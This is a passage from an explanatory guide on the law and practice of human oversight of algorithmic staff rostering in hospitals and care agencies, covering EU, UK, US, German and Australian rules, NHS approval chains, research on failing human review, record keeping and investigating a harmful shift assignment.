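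The people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so. Any decision to suspend or close an account must be made by a human. In a dispute, a court can order the platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential. Representatives can request a review on a worker's behalf, which helps if she is afraid to complain in her own name. The directive also prohibits retaliation.

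### Where the directive applies

EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which reports a survey by the news site EUobserver. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) lists the same four. In late November, Human Rights Watch had counted all of these except Lithuania.

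Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already met some of the requirements of the EU Platform Work Directive, according to 444, and Malta and Cyprus have laws on platform workers' employment status. The main provisions of a Czech draft law should take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026). Poland published a draft in August that would go further than the directive requires. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had no draft in late September, when its upper house asked the government for one. Two months later, Human Rights Watch still listed Germany among eight countries without a draft.

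Workers in countries that missed the deadline usually can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The European Commission can take those governments to court, but an aide who wants an explanation now must rely on the GDPR, her contract and existing national law. A platform can still adopt the two-week reply voluntarily, and it has little reason to wait because it will probably have to build the procedure anyway.

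### The UK since February 2026

UK workers have different rights, because the directive doesn't apply there and the UK has changed its own version of the GDPR. Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced Article 22. Erskine-Fox explains in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that the new rules took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not cover earlier decisions. She describes the change as a move from a general ban with narrow exceptions to a more permissive system based on safeguards.

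The amended UK version of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in it. If such a decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, the employer must tell the worker about it and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the result. A UK home care agency can therefore let software allocate an aide's hours without first showing that this is necessary for her contract. The aide can no longer object just because a computer made the decision, but she can ask how to reach someone who can change it.

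Stricter limits still apply to sensitive data, including health data. If software uses an aide's medical history to decide whether she gets work, with no meaningful human involvement, the employer generally needs her explicit consent or a specific legal basis that serves a substantial public interest. Managers should check whether the software uses sickness records before they switch on automatic allocation.

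How much checking counts as meaningful isn't yet settled. The government can define it in regulations, and on 31 March 2026 the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, opened a consultation on new guidance. Until there are firmer rules, an employer that says a person was involved should record what that person looked at and what they could have changed.

Since 19 June 2026, organisations have also had to follow a statutory procedure for data protection complaints, according to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*. They must acknowledge a complaint within 30 days, investigate it without undue delay and tell the person the outcome. A worker can use this procedure if her employer ignores a request for her data, and can go to the regulator if the employer's answer doesn't resolve the complaint.

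### Notice and pay in the United States

Predictable-scheduling laws in the United States mainly govern how far ahead workers learn their shifts. Oregon has a statewide law, and cities including Seattle, New York and Chicago have their own. These laws typically require about two weeks' notice and extra pay for many later changes. Most cover shops, restaurants or hotels, but Chicago's also covers healthcare workers who earn less than a set limit and work for a large enough employer.

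These laws generally don't require an employer to explain why a worker got a particular shift. If E worked in Chicago and the law covered her, her employer would have met the notice requirement by publishing her weekend shifts six weeks ahead, even though it had entered her request late. If it added a Saturday shift with five days' notice, she could usually refuse it, or work it and receive an extra hour's pay. She could check the notice and the extra pay with a calendar and a payslip, without any information about the software.

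A union can often find out more, because federal labour law requires most private employers to give unions information relevant to grievances they are handling. If E belonged to a union at a private hospital, her representative could ask for the recorded date of her request and the rule used to refuse it, and seek a correction through the grievance procedure in the union's contract.

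## Organising oversight and accountability in a care provider

The matron who reviewed E's refused weekend could correct it because she had authority over the roster, but she could not prevent the next mistake by herself. That also depended on whoever had let requests wait a week before entering them, chosen a lower penalty for late ones, and decided how many nurses the ward would employ. A care provider (the hospital, nursing home or agency responsible for the care) needs to name these people before a roster goes wrong, because afterwards each of them can easily blame someone else.

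### Who answers for what

Responsibility for a fault should lie with whoever could have known about it and had the power to change it.

| Who | Answers for | Should be able to say |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Software that applies the rules it is given and reports when it can't | Which hard constraints the program relaxed, and on which dates |
| Care provider | The rules, the penalty weights and the staff records | Who chose each weight, and when someone last reviewed it |
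| Roster manager | Publishing the roster | What they checked before approving it |
| Nurse in charge | Safety on the day | What they did about a problem, and whom they told |
| Board | Enough staff, and the decision to use the system | What they did when reports showed a shortage |

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets a test it calls "tracing", which requires that a system's behaviour can be traced to a person who understood it and could influence it. In its example, an arrangement fails the test because the manager responsible on paper can neither understand nor change the system.

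The vendor and the hospital share responsibility for default settings. If a vendor ships a product that gives requested days off a weight of 0, the vendor has to disclose this. A hospital that runs the product for a year without looking at the weights has accepted them, so it also has to answer for the refused requests. After an update, the vendor must announce what changed, and the hospital must test the product again.

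The nurse in charge can move a colleague to a busier part of the ward, phone the on-call manager or ask for an empty bed to stay closed, but she can't hire anyone. She should therefore be accountable for reporting a dangerous shortage and using the help available, not for the shortage itself.

In a small home care agency, the owner may choose the rules, make the roster and approve it. Recording the owner's name against all three tasks does not add a check. The owner could ask a senior aide to read the roster before it goes out, and give the aide authority to hold it back.

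### The NHS approval chain

Guidance published in 2020 by NHS England and NHS Improvement offers a model for larger organisations. It recommends that the person who created a roster approve it first, followed by a senior member of clinical staff. Matrons and service managers make sure that their areas follow the rostering policy. Executive directors are responsible for the rostering system and answer to the board for compliance, while the chief executive and the board have overall responsibility for adequate rostering. A single accountable officer, who sits on the board or reports directly to it, should lead the group that runs the system. A more recent policy from Worcestershire Acute Hospitals NHS Trust still cites the guidance.

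Individual trusts assign these roles to specific posts. Under ELFT's *roster policy* (2022), a head nurse, service manager or designated deputy approves the finished roster and every shift that needs temporary staff. At RDaSH, another NHS trust, the *rostering policy and procedure* makes the director of people and organisational development responsible to the board for e-rostering. A steering group meets monthly, and the policy requires reports of short staffing to be investigated and recurrences prevented.

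The national guidance also lists measures for the board.

| Measure | Target or timing | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical staff on the system | More than 90 per cent | Whether their records are right |
| Rosters approved six weeks ahead | Reported monthly | Whether anyone read them |
| Shifts filled automatically | Reported monthly | Whether the shifts were suitable |
| Difference between contracted and delivered hours | Less than 13 hours per full-time post | Who worked nights and weekends |
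| Nurses' actual absence against the planned allowance | Reported monthly | The worst days within the month |

These measures can lead to useful changes. Leicestershire Partnership NHS Trust went from approving rosters an average of 3.4 weeks ahead to 5.37 weeks, giving staff almost two weeks' more notice, even though it added 25 rosters to the system over the same period.

But a board could meet every target in the table while a ward regularly had nobody qualified to take charge at night. The share of shifts filled automatically is a particularly poor measure of quality, because a manager can raise it by leaving bad assignments alone. The board should also see the number of shifts without a qualified nurse in charge, the number of quick returns, and the serious errors that staff found after the schedule was published.

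The statistics report that Miah describes at ELFT already contains some of the data needed to audit roster approvals. It lists both approvers' names and the dates they approved each roster, along with the percentages of unfilled shifts and of shifts with warnings. An auditor could look for rosters that a senior manager approved despite many warnings, or count how many the same person approved on the last day before the deadline. If one manager approved 14 rosters in an afternoon, the provider would do very well on the deadline measure, but the second approver's check might be worth very little.

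NHS England and NHS Improvement recommend auditing each ward at least every six months and holding regular "check-and-challenge" meetings of the senior staff who approve rosters. They also expect any local rule that departs from national guidance to have evidence and an auditable process behind it. A ward that wants to allow seven night shifts in a row would have to explain why to somebody outside the ward.

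### One nurse among 13

The committee that reviews fairness alerts at the Taiwanese hospital has eight nursing managers, two IT staff, a clinical ethicist, a legal adviser and one elected nurse, according to *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*.

The mix of skills is sensible. A lawyer may notice a breach of working-time law that the IT staff would miss, and the managers can change a ward's practice. But the elected nurse has one vote in 13, and the eight managers can outvote her even if the ethicist, the lawyer and both IT staff side with her. Four nurse managers also helped set the optimiser's weights. If any of them sit on the committee, they are reviewing their own decision.

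The nurse can have real influence only if she has some rights that don't depend on winning a vote. She should be able to put an item on the agenda, see the same data as the managers, and get a written answer when the committee rejects a proposal. She also needs permission to report back to the other nurses, paid time to prepare, and a deputy for meetings that fall after her night shifts. A stronger right would let her suspend a change to the weights until the committee has seen how it would have changed last month's roster. The managers could still approve the change after that.

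The committee's monthly review is also limited because it starts from alerts. *Beyond accuracy* (2026) makes a similar point about public services, where appointing competent reviewers isn't enough because oversight also depends on which outputs reach them. It recommends recording who justifies an assessment, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. The published tests in Taiwan compare nurses only by experience, so they would raise no alert if part-time nurses had far too many weekend shifts. The elected nurse is the member most likely to hear about such a problem from colleagues, so the agenda should include complaints as well as alerts.

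### When people can't do the checking assigned to them

Committees and approvers are useful only if they can find mistakes. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that they usually can't. He examined 41 policies, including laws and guidance documents, on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that are "solely" automated, 14 rely on human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input.

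Green objects that an organisation can avoid the restrictions on solely automated decisions by adding somebody to click "approve". Giving that person discretion to overrule the algorithm doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to follow algorithms' incorrect advice and overrule their correct advice. Police in London, for example, judged matches from a facial recognition system to be correct at three times the true rate. Meaningful input is also supposed to come from people who understand the system, but studies have found that explanations can increase trust in bad advice. Green also points out that an organisation buys an algorithm because it makes better predictions than staff do, then asks the same staff to detect when its predictions are wrong.

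Green therefore also concludes that if the human check doesn't work, requiring one makes a poor system look safe and shifts the blame from the leaders who chose it to the staff who use it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he and his colleagues had chosen to use the technology.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

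One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained out. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Managers had also ignored recurring trouble with the plant's filters. Newspapers still blamed the accident mainly on human error.

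Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but argues that they acted on wrong information in a plant that others had designed and managed. Accident histories can't show how often this happens, and she does not discuss rostering. But a nurse who takes over a night shift without knowing that the optimiser relaxed a rule to fill it is in a similar position.

Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions about people, such as whether a defendant will reoffend. Some parts of a roster are easier to check. A validator can find every day shift that follows a night shift, and a head nurse may know about a bereavement that isn't in any record. Green's argument applies most strongly when a manager must approve a learned acuity score or a ranking of aides using only the information on the screen. He acknowledges that oversight can work better, as in a US child welfare service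 whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

### What effective oversight needs

Oversight can still work under the right conditions. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) lists four: the overseer can change the outcome, knows when and how to do so, is in control of their own actions, and wants to prevent the harm. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that fatigue can undermine the third. A head nurse approving a roster at the end of a night shift may have the authority, information and motivation to correct it, but miss a mistake because she is tired.

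Formal authority also isn't enough if it is too difficult to use. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) includes time, effort and cost among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible. A manager may be free to reject a roster but have nobody to make another one before the publication deadline. The manager's approval is a formality unless someone keeps a day free to redo rejected rosters.

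Green thinks oversight could work, but he wants organisations to prove it in experiments before they adopt a system, and then to monitor the oversight once the system is in use. The two sides therefore disagree mainly about what to assume when oversight hasn't been tested, and a provider can settle this for itself by testing its own reviewers.

The provider can use the training exercise suggested earlier, an old roster with planted errors, and count how many errors the reviewers correct. *EduPanel* (2026) used this method with experts who checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos. The experts caught 44 per cent of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the correct ratings. Larger errors were easier to spot, but the experts caught only 55 per cent of the largest. They rarely changed their own ratings, even when they seemed to recognise that the AI was wrong.

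Rating a video is a matter of judgement, so a head nurse might do much better when the error is a missing qualification. The unchanged ratings are a useful warning, though. A ward that runs this test should count the errors fixed in the final schedule, because an error that someone notices but doesn't fix still affects the nurse who works the shift.

### Sixty alerts a day

Time is the easiest condition to check. If a system raises 60 alerts a day and each takes three minutes to read, check and settle, the work takes three hours a day, or 90 hours over 30 days. That is more than three times the 26 hours a month that the Taiwanese system saved.

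Now suppose the roster manager has only one hour. She can give each alert one minute, or give 20 alerts the full three minutes and ignore the other 40. If six of the 60 are serious and she picks 20 at random, she will check two of the six on average. If the software puts the serious ones at the top, she can check all six and 14 others.

Sorting them correctly is difficult. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) warns that too strict an alert threshold gives reviewers too many alerts, while too loose a threshold misses harm. In that study of hiring software, a threshold tuned on one set of data worked poorly on another. A hospital should therefore set its thresholds using its own rosters and check a few cases just below those thresholds each month.

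Many alerts may also have the same cause. If 35 of the 60 come from one out-of-date list of qualifications, correcting the list leaves 25 alerts, which take an hour and a quarter. The provider then has to give the manager another 15 minutes or pass some of the alerts to someone else. If it does neither, it can't fairly blame the manager for missing the last five.

### Is a roster optimiser high-risk under the EU AI Act?

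The EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use "high-risk" systems, but a roster optimiser may not be high-risk, or even count as an AI system. The Act's definition requires software that infers how to produce its output, and leaves out programs that only carry out rules written by people. Guidelines from the European Commission also exclude some mathematical optimisation systems. A solver that searches for rosters under handwritten constraints is therefore a borderline case.

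If the software does count as AI, it may be high-risk, depending on its purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes systems intended "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics", as well as systems for monitoring and evaluating workers or making decisions that affect the terms of their employment.

| Software | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Optimiser that uses only contract hours, leave and qualifications | Probably not high-risk, though someone could argue that a qualification is a personal characteristic |
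| Forecast of a ward's workload | Probably not high-risk, because it estimates patients' needs |
| Matching that ranks aides by how often they accept or cancel shifts | Probably high-risk, because it uses their behaviour |
| Optimiser that uses scores for individual performance | Probably high-risk |

The Taiwanese system would probably belong in the last row if a hospital used it in the EU. It calculates a weighted "professionalism score" for each nurse from performance evaluations (35 per cent), experience (25 per cent), certifications (20 per cent), patient satisfaction (15 per cent) and collaboration with peers (5 per cent). It balances this score against the nurse's fatigue when it assigns shifts.

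Matching software could also be high-risk without any such score. If it decides how many hours an aide on a variable contract gets each week, she could argue that it affects the terms of her employment. The Act has an exception for software that does only a narrow or preparatory task and poses no significant risk, but the exception never applies to software that profiles people, for example by predicting how reliable a worker will be. A buyer should ask the vendor to state in writing how it classifies the software and why.

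The Act's vocabulary can cause confusion here, because its "provider" is usually the vendor and the hospital or agency is the "deployer". A deployer of a high-risk system has to:

- assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support
- make sure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative
- monitor the system, and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk
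- keep the automatic logs for at least six months
- tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work.

The vendor has to design the system so that people can oversee it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* points out that this includes helping overseers stay aware that they may rely too much on its output. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) adds that oversight should make decisions traceable and reversible. A manager can reverse a night shift assignment only until the shift starts, so a monthly review comes too late for most of these assignments.

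The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if the decision wasn't fully automated, so it could help a worker whose manager approved the software's recommendation. People can also complain to the market surveillance authority.

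Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date for high-risk uses such as employment to 2 December 2027, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The right to an explanation relies on the same classification, so workers may find it hard to use before then. Systems already on the market by the deadline can be exempt from many of the duties until their design changes significantly. A hospital that signs a three-year contract now should include the duties it wants in the terms.

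### Works councils and union inspection

German employees may already have a stronger right than advance notice. Under the Works Constitution Act, an elected works council has to agree to when daily working hours start and end and how they are spread over the week, including in duty rosters. The council also has a say over technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If it can't agree with the employer, the decision goes to a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair.

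A works council can therefore block rostering rules, whereas the elected nurse in Taiwan could only vote against them. The council and the employer can agree once on rules such as a limit on consecutive nights, then negotiate only the exceptions. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats outside expertise as necessary, so the council can much more easily get the employer to pay for an expert.

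The council has no similar veto over how many nurses the hospital employs, so it can influence how a shortage is spread among staff but can't end it. Many German hospitals and care homes have different arrangements. Public ones have staff councils, and church-run ones follow the churches' own rules on staff representation.

In New South Wales, the *Work Health and Safety Amendment (Digital Work Systems) Bill 2025*, as introduced, requires employers to ensure, as far as reasonably practicable, that work allocation by algorithms, AI and other software doesn't put workers' health and safety at risk. Employers must consider whether it leads to excessive workloads, unreasonable performance measures, excessive surveillance or discrimination. The bill also lets union officials with a safety entry permit require help to inspect a system when they suspect a relevant breach.

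A parliament can amend a bill and bring parts of it into force on different dates, so providers and unions should check the current text of the state's Work Health and Safety Act 2011 before relying on the inspection power.

This approach suits rostering because an official could raise the question on the basis of excessive workload alone, without having to show that the software counts as AI or uses personal traits. The roster on a screen would reveal little, so the official should ask for the rest rules, the penalty weights, the list of relaxed constraints, and a count of short rests over several months.

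### Records to keep

An inspector, a committee or a court can only examine what the provider has saved. Many systems overwrite a roster when someone edits it, so the provider has to decide what to keep before anything goes wrong.

| Record | What it can settle later |
|---|---|
| The system's first draft and the published roster | Whether the software or a person made the assignment |
| The software version, rules and weights on that date | Whether the same settings would produce the same roster |
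| Staff records and requests as they stood on that date | Whether the software had the right information |
| Relaxed constraints and the validator's report | Whether anyone could have seen the problem before publication |
| Approvers' names, the time each spent and their comments | Whether the approval involved a real check |
| Alerts and what happened to each | Whether reviewers had enough time |
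| Changes on the day and reports of short staffing | Who warned whom, and when |

The override log belongs with these records. Keeping logs for six months may satisfy the AI Act, but some hospital checks need a longer period. A nurse who compares six months of night shifts and then files a grievance will still need the oldest roster after the six months have passed. A year is a more practical minimum, and the provider should keep anything connected with an open complaint until the case ends. Access to reasons for sick leave and private requests should be tighter, and these details don't have to be in every copy.

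### After a harmful assignment

Suppose the Thursday night shift from the first six-nurse example goes ahead. The optimiser relaxed the rule on who may take charge and assigned D, who isn't authorised. A patient gets worse at 2 am, and a doctor arrives an hour late because D doesn't know the procedure for urgent calls.

The on-call manager first has to make the ward safe by sending someone who can take charge, and has to check whether D is rostered for any other nights. Someone saves the roster, settings and logs before anyone reruns the optimiser. A senior member of staff tells the patient or family what happened. In England, the law requires care providers to do this after serious safety incidents. D needs support too, and should hear early that the investigation covers the whole chain of decisions.

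The hospital then searches the other wards' rosters for the same fault, because the software may have relaxed the rule there too without a clear warning. Until someone has checked, the hospital should keep the relaxation switch off and plan manually for any shift that can't be filled within the rules.

The investigator should be someone who neither approved the roster nor chose the software. For each person in the chain, the investigator asks what they knew, what they could have changed, and how much time they had.

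| Who | What the investigator finds | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The relaxed rule appeared only in a breakdown of the total penalty | Show every relaxed rule on the approval screen |
| Care provider | Nobody had decided who may turn on relaxation | Require a named manager's agreement for each use |
| Roster manager | She approved the roster in two minutes, with 11 others waiting | Give her enough time, and block approval until she has answered each relaxed rule |
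| D | D rang the on-call manager at 9 pm and was told to carry on | Give the on-call manager a list of qualified nurses to phone |
| Board | Two earlier reports had said that three qualified nurses were too few | Pay for a fourth nurse to qualify for nights |

An investigation that looked only at D's actions would probably conclude that D should have known the procedure for urgent calls. Training D on it would be worthwhile, but the next unauthorised nurse could still end up in the same situation.

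The roster manager may still deserve criticism. If she had had an hour to read a clear warning on the approval screen, publishing the roster would have been her mistake. Checking the time, information and authority at each stage helps establish which of these situations applied, and more than one person may be at fault.

After making the changes, the hospital reruns the old roster to see whether the software now reports the problem and blocks approval. The hospital also tells D and the patient's family what it changed. Under the AI Act, a hospital using a high-risk system would also have to report a serious incident to the vendor and the authorities. The software fixes may take a week, but training another nurse could take months. The board should keep the case open until the fourth nurse is qualified, with a bank nurse or a colleague from another ward on call for the nights that A, B and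 C can't cover.
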